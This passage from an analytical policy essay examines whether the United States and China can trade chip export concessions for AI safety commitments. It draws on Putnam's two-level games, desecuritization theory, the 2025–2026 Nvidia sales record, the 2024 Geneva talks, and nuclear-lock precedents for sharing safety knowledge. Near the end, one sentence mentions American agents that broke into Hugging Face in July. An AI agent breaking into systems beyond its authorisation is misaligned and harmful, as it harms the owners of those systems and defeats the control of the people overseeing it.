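Now suppose that many voters and members of Congress see any sale of chips to China as a betrayal, so the administration loses 1 unit from a sale of any size. The most it can sell without being worse off than with no deal falls to two-thirds of the full quantity. If the loss is 2 units, the only possible deal is for exactly half, and neither side gains from it. If the loss is more than 2, no deal is possible.

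Negotiators can often save a deal by making a concession smaller, because an industry that opposes a tariff cut will object less to a small one. But shipping fewer chips does little to reassure people who oppose selling them at all.

Labeling chips a security matter also brings in other officials. Trade negotiators can settle most of a soybean deal themselves, but the Defense, State and Energy departments can review an application to export a controlled chip, and their officials gain nothing if China buys more soybeans. Finally, the label gives legislators a reason to ban chip exports.

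### Getting a deal approved at home

Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and domestic groups at the other, and a move that makes sense at one may be ruinous at the other. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval at home a government's *win-set*. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

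Putnam counted as approval any decision at home that an agreement needs to take effect, with or without a vote, including one by a government department, a trade union or an army. A president can license chips without asking the Senate, but he still needs officials to issue the licences and Congress not to ban them.

A small win-set can be an advantage. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, American officials warned Panama that they could not concede more because the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. In the chip example, a domestic cost of 1 rules out the largest shipments, which are the worst deals for the United States. Raising the cost further helps less and less, and above 2 the win-sets no longer overlap.

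Putnam also distinguished breaking a promise by choice from *involuntary defection*, in which a leader cannot get the promise carried out at home, as happened to Satō over textiles. If a president promised China three years of licences and Congress banned the sales after one, Beijing would have tested its models for a year in return for a third of the promised chips. It also could not be sure that the president had wanted to keep the promise, since a leader who regrets a deal has reason to blame the legislature.

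Publicity tends to shrink the win-set, because it draws in people who would lose little if the talks failed. Putnam's example is the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran in exchange for the release of hostages, which collapsed as soon as they became public. A chips-for-safety deal could hardly stay secret, since Nvidia's investors expect to hear about its sales to China every quarter.

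Domestic divisions can also make agreement easier. Putnam pointed out that a negotiator may find "silent allies" in the other side's domestic politics. For Beijing, the most useful one was Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years telling Washington that export controls only helped Chinese competitors. When Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, Beijing lost the strongest American supporter of its demand for looser controls.

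### Selling as a way out of security

*Desecuritization* means moving an issue out of the security category and back into ordinary politics or trade. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, a review of how researchers had used the idea, Lene Hansen (2012) explained that officials cannot desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement would still be talk about threats. They have to start treating it as something else.

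Putting a price on a controlled chip does this. Hansen did not write about export licences, but her four forms of desecuritization describe different things that might be happening when a government sells one:

| Form | What happens | How it might apply to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Change through stabilization | People discuss the issue in other terms while the larger conflict remains, as in Cold War détente | Washington sells some chips during a truce and can stop at any time |
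| Replacement | Another threat takes its place | Officials stop worrying about one chip and start worrying about a better one |
| Rearticulation | A political solution removes the original danger | China accepts limits that make its use of the chips safe |
| Silencing | The issue drops out of discussion without a solution | Officials approve sales without weighing the danger |

Rearticulation is the most lasting form, though Hansen warned that no conflict is ever settled for good. It is also the only form that addresses the danger itself. Trading chips for minerals would leave the danger unchanged. A safety commitment could remove part of it, but not the part that comes from the Chinese military.

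The sales of 2025 and 2026 look most like a mixture of stabilization and replacement. Officials kept describing chips in security terms while licensing their sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", which would hold back Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said the sales would strengthen American technology while protecting national security. The administration kept newer chips off the Chinese market and turned its attention to Chinese companies renting them abroad.

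There were also signs of silencing. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Copenhagen scholars wanted issues to return to open debate, but a deal that officials hurry through would take chips out of the security category without that debate.

### What Washington gave and received

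The Biden administration's October 2022 controls required licences for Nvidia's best chips and the machines that make such chips, and officials refused most applications. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from the summer of 2025, calls this a "freeze-in-place" strategy because it set a fixed limit on the performance of chips sold to China. Biden's officials maintained that the controls were not open to negotiation, and in 2024 they declined to trade them for safety commitments.

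Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export rules. On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told the company that it now needed a licence for the H20 as well. Trump raised tariffs on China to 125% the same day, a few days after China imposed export controls on seven rare earths. The two governments exchanged no concessions at the time.

China then slowed its rare earth licences, and carmakers in several countries ran short of magnets for motors. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip design software. After talks in London in June, China promised faster licences, and Washington lifted the software restrictions. Rhodium Group calls such restrictions "transactional", meaning the government imposes them to bargain, unlike "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry.

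On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Lutnick suggested that this was part of an exchange for rare earth magnets, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate a month earlier that there would be no such exchange. American officials also claimed for the first time that they had always meant the April block as a bargaining chip. This claim gave reason to doubt later security claims, because either the block's security justification had been at least partly a pretext, or officials had given up a security measure under pressure and were covering it up.

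In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. Nvidia said later that month that no regulation required the payment. China offered nothing in return for this step, and the money would have come from American companies.

The Busan truce of October 2025 was a clearer exchange. The United States put off for a year its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its newest rare earth controls for the same period. Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's best chip at the time. Xi mentioned AI only as one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate.

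In December 2025, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the computing power of the H20, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. A January 2026 rule then replaced almost automatic refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule limited shipments to China to half of what the company sold to American customers, and required buyers to be screened and independent testers in the United States to check the chips.

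Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect its 25% as a tariff on imports. This probably avoided a legal problem, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

| Date | What the United States gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first controls | Nothing | Nothing |
| April 2025, H20 block | Nothing | Nothing at the time |
| July 2025, H20 reversal | Licences for a weak chip | Rare earth magnets, according to Lutnick |
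| August 2025, revenue share | Nothing more | A promised 15% of sales |
| October 2025, Busan truce | A year without the affiliates rule | A year without new rare earth controls |
| December 2025, H200 approval | Licences for a much stronger chip | 25% of sales |

AI safety does not appear in the published terms of any of these steps. The January rule required tests of the chips, not of the AI models that Chinese companies would train on them. China may have made an unpublished safety promise, but this is unlikely, because the administration could have used such a promise to answer the heavy criticism it faced over the H200.

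The tariff revenue was also small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. A 25% tariff on all of those sales would be $600 million for the quarter, while China has promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year. The revenue may have helped Trump present the sales as a good deal, but it can hardly have been the reason for them.

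### What Beijing did with the offer

Chinese officials discouraged purchases almost as soon as Washington allowed them. Two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Rhodium Group noted that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already barred the H20, although officials had not enforced them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

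The H200 followed a similar course at first. Washington allowed small quantities from February 2026, and they brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). Sales then picked up, and several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. But by November, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

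Putnam's theory of two-level games applies to China too, although China's legislature doesn't block the leadership's decisions. One of his examples is the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. In China, customs officers and regulators can hold up a purchase that Washington has licensed and Chinese companies want. Internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance need chips now, while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain if those companies have to buy from them.

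A domestic political loss on the Chinese side would narrow the range of possible deals, just as an American one does. If the leadership lost 1 unit by accepting American chips after telling the country to become self-reliant, China would need at least two-thirds of the full quantity instead of half. If the American side also lost 1 unit, two-thirds would be the only quantity both sides could accept.

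Xi could probably order customs to release the chips, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong seem to be stuck because of his government's policy rather than because he is unable to keep a promise. But it is hard to tell whether he faces a real constraint, because outsiders can see which shipments clear customs but not the arguments behind the decision.

Beijing may also have a reason to refuse apart from domestic politics. Some American officials wanted to allow exports of better chips to China as Chinese chips improved, so that Nvidia could keep competing with Huawei. Rhodium Group pointed out that this "sliding scale" rewards China for developing its own chips, because each improvement would lead Washington to loosen its controls. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would have little reason to give up anything for the chips on offer.

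### Treasury against Commerce

The American government has also been divided over chips, as a dispute over the Singapore company Megaspeed showed. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and investigators suspect it of helping Chinese firms get around the controls. The company says there is no evidence it exported chips to China illegally. According to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative all wanted to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but the Commerce Department had not done so.

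Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. Two days later, Bessent complained on television that Commerce "has the pen". The November rule on rented computing power, which his own department helped to direct, followed within days.

Bessent, who negotiates with China on trade, wanted tighter enforcement of the chip controls, and the department that enforces them resisted, though one might expect trade officials to favour selling chips and security officials to oppose it. His position makes sense for a negotiator. If Chinese companies can get the best chips through Singapore, promises to license weaker ones or to add no new controls are worth little to them.

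The administration has not been clear about which chips it is willing to sell, which may leave Chinese officials unsure what is on offer. Bessent said that Trump wanted China to receive nothing "above H100s", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But the H200 that Trump approved is an improved H100, with more and faster memory. Bessent may have meant chips of a later generation, which would match Trump's repeated statements that China should not get Blackwells.

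Putnam thought that a divided government is sometimes easier to reach a deal with than one committed to a single policy. That fits the summer of 2025, when Nvidia persuaded part of the administration to reverse the block on H20 chip sales. By late 2026 the division was a weakness, because Congress was demanding records of the Commerce Department's decisions. Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

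### Congress and the midterms

The Commerce Department can currently allow or block most chip exports without asking Congress. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to limit that power with the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill.

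A year later, in early December 2026, congressional leaders went much further and agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The chip bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades. Trump vetoed one in 2020, and Congress overrode him.

The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over changes to the rules. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips go.

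The Overwatch Act would do the most to limit what a president could offer. If it took effect in December 2026, Trump could not license a Blackwell before mid-2028, about seven months before he leaves office. He could still offer the H200, but Beijing has mostly turned it away. The act would therefore block the chips that China might make concessions to get.

The Chip Security Act could make a limited deal easier. If American officials could see where licensed chips were, they would worry less that a shipment to an internet company might end up with the Chinese military. In the example, that would lower *d*, the extra danger the chips create, and might make selling them less politically damaging. But Beijing, which has accused Nvidia of building flaws into its chips, might refuse a chip that reported its own location.

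The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress from 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House, said he would work to keep the chip restrictions in the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Because both parties sponsor the bills, the change of control probably matters more for oversight than for legislation, as Democrats will chair the committees that can demand documents and testimony about any future sale.

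### Whether the record makes a safety deal more likely

An optimist could say that chip controls have proved negotiable. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, promised licences for it in July, and within a year of the block had licensed a much stronger chip. If officials can trade a security measure for magnets, they can trade one for safety tests.

Washington gave way in 2025 because factories were running out of magnets. China has no comparable means of making the United States give something up in exchange for a safety commitment. The Busan truce is a better precedent because both sides announced what they were giving up, but the United States offered a delay in new controls rather than chips.

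A pessimist could say that the sales damaged both the security claim and American leverage. Beijing never accepted the claim, so the sales could do little to weaken it there. Allies may have found it harder to accept, since the United States was asking Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales to China while letting Nvidia make some. But the Dutch and Japanese governments had resisted American pressure before the H200 approvals, so it is hard to say how much difference the sales made.

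In Congress, the security claim grew stronger. The timing suggests that this was not simply a result of the scandal around Huang, whom reports linked to a former Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for China, a suspicion Beijing rejects. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill already included the three measures in July 2026, four months before the scandal. Rhodium Group had predicted a year earlier that Congress would push back if the administration kept compromising on security. The sales seem to have helped provoke the restrictions, the opposite of what one would expect if trade desecuritized chips.

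There is a stronger case that the United States lost leverage. Washington approved H200 sales to China without asking Beijing for anything in return, so a US negotiator who offered H200s in exchange for safety tests would be offering something Chinese companies were already allowed to buy. To interest Beijing, the negotiator would need to offer a better chip, access to rented computing power or a pause in new controls. Congress is close to banning sales of better chips to China, and the Overwatch Act also covers rented computing power.

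That leaves the pause as the most practical offer, and Busan shows that China will give something in return for one. But the supply of rare earths it gave there was much easier to check than a safety test would be.

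## Keeping technical safety talks separate

Washington and Beijing could discuss AI safety separately from trade, even if they never agree on what chip or tariff concessions a safety commitment should earn. Under this approach, called compartmentalization, specialists from the two countries would keep comparing their tests of AI models however badly the trade talks were going.

### What a separate track needs

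The two governments would need a written agenda of what the talks will cover and exclude. Otherwise either side can use a meeting to raise its biggest grievance, which is more likely when both treat AI as a security matter. A Chinese official who discussed AI without protesting against US chip controls might look weak in Beijing, as might an American official in Congress who didn't bring up Chinese surveillance.

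The talks also need people who know how to test a model and someone who can approve the next step. MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to pair senior officials with technical experts. In July 2026 they mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, and they thought his presence would make the first meeting too political. The trade negotiator He Lifeng led the Chinese side instead.

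Security rules make it hard to bring the right specialists to the talks. Some of the Americans who know most about dangerous AI capabilities do classified testing and can say little about it. In 2020, the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it linked to programmes that help the Chinese military. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the researchers would reveal secrets.

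Specialists who meet may later come under suspicion. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together to protect nuclear material from theft. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the joint work stopped.

The specialists need rules on what they may share, preferably before they meet, so that nobody has to decide alone during a conversation. Under American export rules, describing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export to China even if the conversation takes place in California. The rules generally exempt information that is already public, so a cautious scientist will stick to published work, which the other side could have read without a meeting.

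Finally, the talks have to continue during disputes over other issues, unlike the climate and arms control talks that China suspended over Taiwan. Simon Thorpe wrote in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, that any US–China diplomatic event can become a "battlefield of strategic competition", even if its subject is unrelated to the dispute.

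The present AI dialogue has little insulation from other disputes because the officials who run it are used to linking issues. Before the Shenzhen summit, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Beijing had linked larger farm purchases to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI discussion did stay separate in Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said that Washington would keep restricting advanced chip sales and that the leaders had not discussed the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. But officials would find it much harder to keep the subject separate for years than the leaders did at one summit.

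### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting lacked most of these things. Singer, like McGuire, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander say this pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

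The delegation lists make the contrast look less sharp. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, on the Chinese side, along with diplomats and Party foreign policy staff. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Its leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, were policy officials. Karman Lucero, a scholar of Chinese law, noted in Project Syndicate in August 2024 that both worked mainly on emerging technology policy.

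The delegations differed more clearly in who led them. The Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his job was managing relations with the United States. The lists don't show who spoke or how much each person knew about AI, and Singer may well be right about the conversation itself.

Each government's account of the meeting omits the other's complaint. In the American version, the United States stressed safe and trustworthy AI and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese version, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and took a stern position on American restrictions. Both sides therefore brought a grievance to Geneva, although American descriptions of the mismatch usually mention only the Chinese one.

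The Chinese text also says that the two sides discussed "各自关切的其他问题". Geopolitechs translates this as "other issues of mutual concern", but the phrase is closer to "other issues of concern to each side". If the agenda included such an item, either side could raise any issue. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's account mentions, so there is some doubt about even the main subject of the talks.

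Chinese state media blamed the Americans for the lack of progress. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited unnamed observers who said Washington's "obsession" with treating AI as a field of competition was hindering cooperation. This is close to arguing that the security framing had closed off technical exchange. However, the Chinese delegation could have discussed testing despite the chip controls, and Chinese officials have their own reasons for treating AI as a matter of national strength.

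As a first meeting, Geneva was not a great disappointment. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that nobody had expected concrete results and that both governments expressed satisfaction afterwards. The two sides had also spent months preparing, so better preparation alone would probably not have made it a success. Specialists cannot get far in one day, so the more serious failure was that no second meeting followed.

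### Safety knowledge that also helps a rival

Even if talks have a strict agenda and the right people, some of the safety knowledge shared would make a rival's AI stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Companies train models on people's ratings to improve their answers, and the same technique can teach a model to respect freedom of speech or to repeat Party doctrine. A test of whether a model can hack computers can also be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally, which is meant to make them easier to check, has sometimes suggested more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

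Making a system safer can also increase the danger, because people trust it more. RAND compares this to giving a driver better brakes, which may encourage faster driving. If the Chinese military had more confidence in its AI, it might use AI in weapons that are still unreliable.

RAND therefore thinks it safer for the two governments to discuss how they manage risks than to discuss technical methods. The United States might even learn more this way. When RAND published the commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to do it.

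Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, were less pessimistic about technical work. Singer is one of the 22 authors. They looked at four areas of research and asked four questions about each:

- Could the work make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways?
- Could it help a rival catch up or get ahead?
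- Could it expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of an electricity grid?
- Could it give a rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a way into a shared system?

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to a rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
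| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

*Protocols*, or written procedures and definitions, do best because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example would be a shared definition of an "AI incident", which the new incident channel needs. Such a standard would also have to specify which incidents companies must report, what they must disclose and who receives the report. The main danger is that a government will push for standards that favour its own companies.

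*Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system, for example that a company used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train it. Checking a claim does not usually improve the system, and the two governments can restrict the checks to facts that both already know. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

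Verification still carries some risk. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how its owners guard it. A country that helped write the checking software might hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people to find flaws.

*Evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do, are more sensitive. To learn how dangerous a model is, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and their methods can be useful to developers. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A good test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon also requires knowledge of biological weapons. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less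 risk.

*Infrastructure* includes shared software and computers. Software for running tests is fairly harmless, and some of it is already public. A shared computing centre would be harder to control, because a researcher could use its machines for work unrelated to safety.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues also deliberately left out the benefits of cooperation. That matters, since protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little the other side lacks. Officials and analysts, including Bessent, mostly want the two countries to discuss testing, which received worse ratings. The two governments could avoid some of the difficulty by agreeing on how to conduct a test (when to run it, who should run it, and what result should stop a release) while keeping the questions and the methods for getting the best performance to themselves.

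Joint work on verification can take years to produce results. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve it, largely because of doubts about measuring Soviet explosions. In 1988, five years after Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire," scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect in 1990.

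### Three proposals for talks without bargaining

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take precautions regardless of what the other did, because it considered them essential to its own security. The talks would help both build safer systems and show each what the other was doing. Officials would handle the more sensitive subjects, and experts outside government would discuss the rest in *Track II* meetings.

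Since neither side's precautions would depend on the other's, there would be nothing to bargain over. The drawback is that the talks would not produce binding limits, though Sheehan sees this as a possible advantage. He also accepts that some shared knowledge will help China. He would be willing to share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary.

That rule is sensible but would be difficult to apply. Nobody can measure safety to within a few percentage points, and RAND's example of research into the inner workings of models shows that researchers may discover only later that a technique improves performance. If an exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests moving to a more general discussion of testing.

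Singer proposes a narrower agenda, beginning with how to test models for the most extreme risks, including how to organise a "red team" that tries to make a model misbehave before its release. Neither side would explain the prompts it uses to make models reveal sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. He wants the American government to consult the companies that build the models, since they are best placed to know which details are sensitive. They also have commercial interests, as he acknowledges, and might advise secrecy to protect a product.

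Singer avoids bargaining by choosing a subject he thinks both governments already want to work on. His evidence is testing by Shanghai AI Lab, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's. One laboratory's work does not show that Chinese officials share its priorities. His agenda also leaves out nearly everything China raised in Geneva, so Beijing might see little reason to send its best people.

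MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular contact between specialists in government agencies on three subjects: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to restricted American models off the agenda. They quote Triolo, who calls the question of access "politically radioactive".

They also think Washington should not use the talks to make China restrict its open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. The specialists could still look for ways to make such models harder to misuse. Anyone who agrees with Mallaby that open-weight models are the main danger will think this gives up too much.

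McGuire wants the dialogue to lead to some limits on AI in both countries, and Triolo wants the governments to agree on red lines on matters such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims unrealistic until the two sides trust each other more. They prefer the example of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which they say the governments negotiated when and where to announce a restraint that each had already chosen. Such a statement can reassure a rival, but by their account this one did not persuade either government to do anything new.

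### Why Washington shared nuclear locks with Moscow

A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that the technology itself partly explains why Washington helped some rivals in this way and not others.

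A scientist can explain the idea of a simple lock for a nuclear weapon without revealing anything about the weapon itself. A more complex lock is part of the weapon's design, and building one takes practical know-how that people pass on by working together. They will work together only if they trust each other to respect the limits, and that trust comes from earlier joint work. Political will and a shared danger are therefore not enough to make sharing the more complex locks possible.

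Ding's cases include China, which the United States considered helping in the 1990s, and Pakistan, which it considered helping after 2001. RAND, drawing on the same history, concludes that a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing in both cases, even though circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness.

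Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, stress that the early locks in the Soviet case were simple, while RAND gives more credit to earlier contact between the two countries. One success is not enough to tell which mattered more. Russia in the 1990s is better evidence that contact matters. American and Russian weapons scientists, some of whom had met through the 1988 experiment, worked together to protect nuclear material in laboratories that had been closed to foreigners for decades.

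Testing an advanced AI model is more like building a complex lock than a simple one, since much of the skill lies in knowing how to question the model. If Ding is right, specialists will need to know each other well before they can share anything useful, which is a reason to start now with dull subjects. China is also more familiar now than it was to American nuclear scientists in the early 1990s. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism, building on long relationships between scientists in the two countries.

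The comparison with nuclear locks has limits. A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, whereas some safety techniques make an AI model more useful. The American government also owned its nuclear locks and could decide to share them. But most of the knowledge about testing advanced AI models belongs to private companies, which might refuse to share it even if the president wanted them to.

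### Which exchanges survive securitization

Separate technical talks are still possible under securitization, but only about knowledge that would do a rival little good. The Cold War exchanges took place while each superpower officially regarded the other as a threat to its survival. Officials were willing to share when they worried more about an accident than about making the other side slightly more capable.

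| Exchange | Likely to survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and international standards | Yes | Anyone can already read them |
| Track II meetings | Usually | Participants cannot commit a government or reveal what they don't know |
| Definitions of incidents and outlines of test procedures | Probably | They contain few secrets |
| Warnings about criminals and terrorists | Probably | Both governments want to stop them |
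| Verification research | In part | Software can be public, but details of chips cannot |
| Dangerous test questions and ways of drawing out a model's full abilities | No | A rival could use them to build a better weapon |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | No | A rival would get access to the model itself |

Academic collaboration has been the most durable channel. Since 2017, American researchers have co-written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country, according to data Bucknall and colleagues took from a research tracker. Their complete data end in 2022, too early to show much effect from the chip controls or the growing alarm about AI. Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author.

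Engineers from both countries also draft AI standards together in a joint committee of two international standards bodies. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an undergraduate essay that was runner-up for a prize, suggests that the committee could agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities. The writer points out that companies avoided tariffs by shipping goods through other countries, and argues that they could not avoid a technical standard this way. But a company could ignore the standard unless its government made it compulsory.

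Official exchanges on AI safety may go the way of those on nuclear security. The United States and China opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject. American and Chinese experts still held a Track II meeting at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. A Chinese state body runs the centre and helped to host the meeting, so even this contact depended on Beijing's permission.

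Moving a subject to Track II keeps people in touch and lets unofficial experts compare ideas about how to test a model. But they cannot order a company to change its tests or assure a president that a cyberattack was an accident. AI incidents need an official channel, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the investor Stephen Wu asking who would be at each end of such a channel.

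The type of security argument matters too. Officials who fear accidents or terrorists can gain from a rival's better precautions, but to those who mainly fear the rival's growing strength, almost any technical help looks like a mistake. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models took the second argument so far that it shut out citizens of friendly countries. Officials who applied the same reasoning to test methods could have ended the exchange with Britain's AI testers as well as any with China.

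Washington's attitude toward talks may also change with the size of the American lead in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI. If a Chinese model caught up, officials in Washington might see the same discussions as much riskier, although the shared dangers would be greater.

### Whether talks without commitments restrain anyone

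One objection to all three proposals is that they would not require either government to do anything it did not already want to do. Whether that makes the talks useless depends on why a government is not taking a precaution.

Suppose each government is deciding whether to make its companies delay their most powerful models for three months of testing. The invented numbers below are one government's payoffs, compared with neither government requiring a delay.

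| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3 | −1 |
| Do not delay, if a lead is worth little | 2 | 0 |
| Do not delay, if a lead is worth a lot | 4 | 0 |

If a lead is worth little, a government does best to delay when its rival does, but not to delay alone. It should delay if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the rival will. A dialogue that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would change its decision, even without any promises. This is the best argument for Sheehan's approach. He expects that without any information, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is racing recklessly.

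If a lead in AI is worth a lot, the two governments face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and talks alone will not get either to delay. That would take reciprocal commitments, a way to check them and a penalty for breaking them.

Precautions differ in how much competitive advantage they give up. Spending a few days testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons reduces a company's lead very little. Some precautions, such as keeping AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, are worth taking even if the rival takes none. But a limit on how capable models may become would give away the advantage that officials in Washington and Beijing are competing for.

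Even when sharing information would be enough, the other side has to believe it. Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word, but he thinks experts can tell in a long discussion whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger and worked on safeguards. They can probably judge the people in the room this way, but a government could send its most thoughtful specialists abroad while its companies skipped safety tests at home. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action.

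An honest exchange could also make matters worse. If American specialists returned convinced that Chinese laboratories hardly tested their models, Washington's estimate might fall from 60% to 30%, and it would no longer have a reason to delay. Chinese specialists could draw a similar conclusion from the American agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Officials would still benefit from knowing, since they could prepare for accidents in the other country, but the knowledge would not lead either country to delay.

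Sheehan admits that his approach may prove insufficient and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Their speed would depend on whether anyone had worked out how to verify a limit. Scientists took two years to get from the joint nuclear measurements of 1988 to a working treaty, even though the treaty's text already existed. American and Chinese specialists could start working on methods for checking AI limits now, before either government agrees to any.
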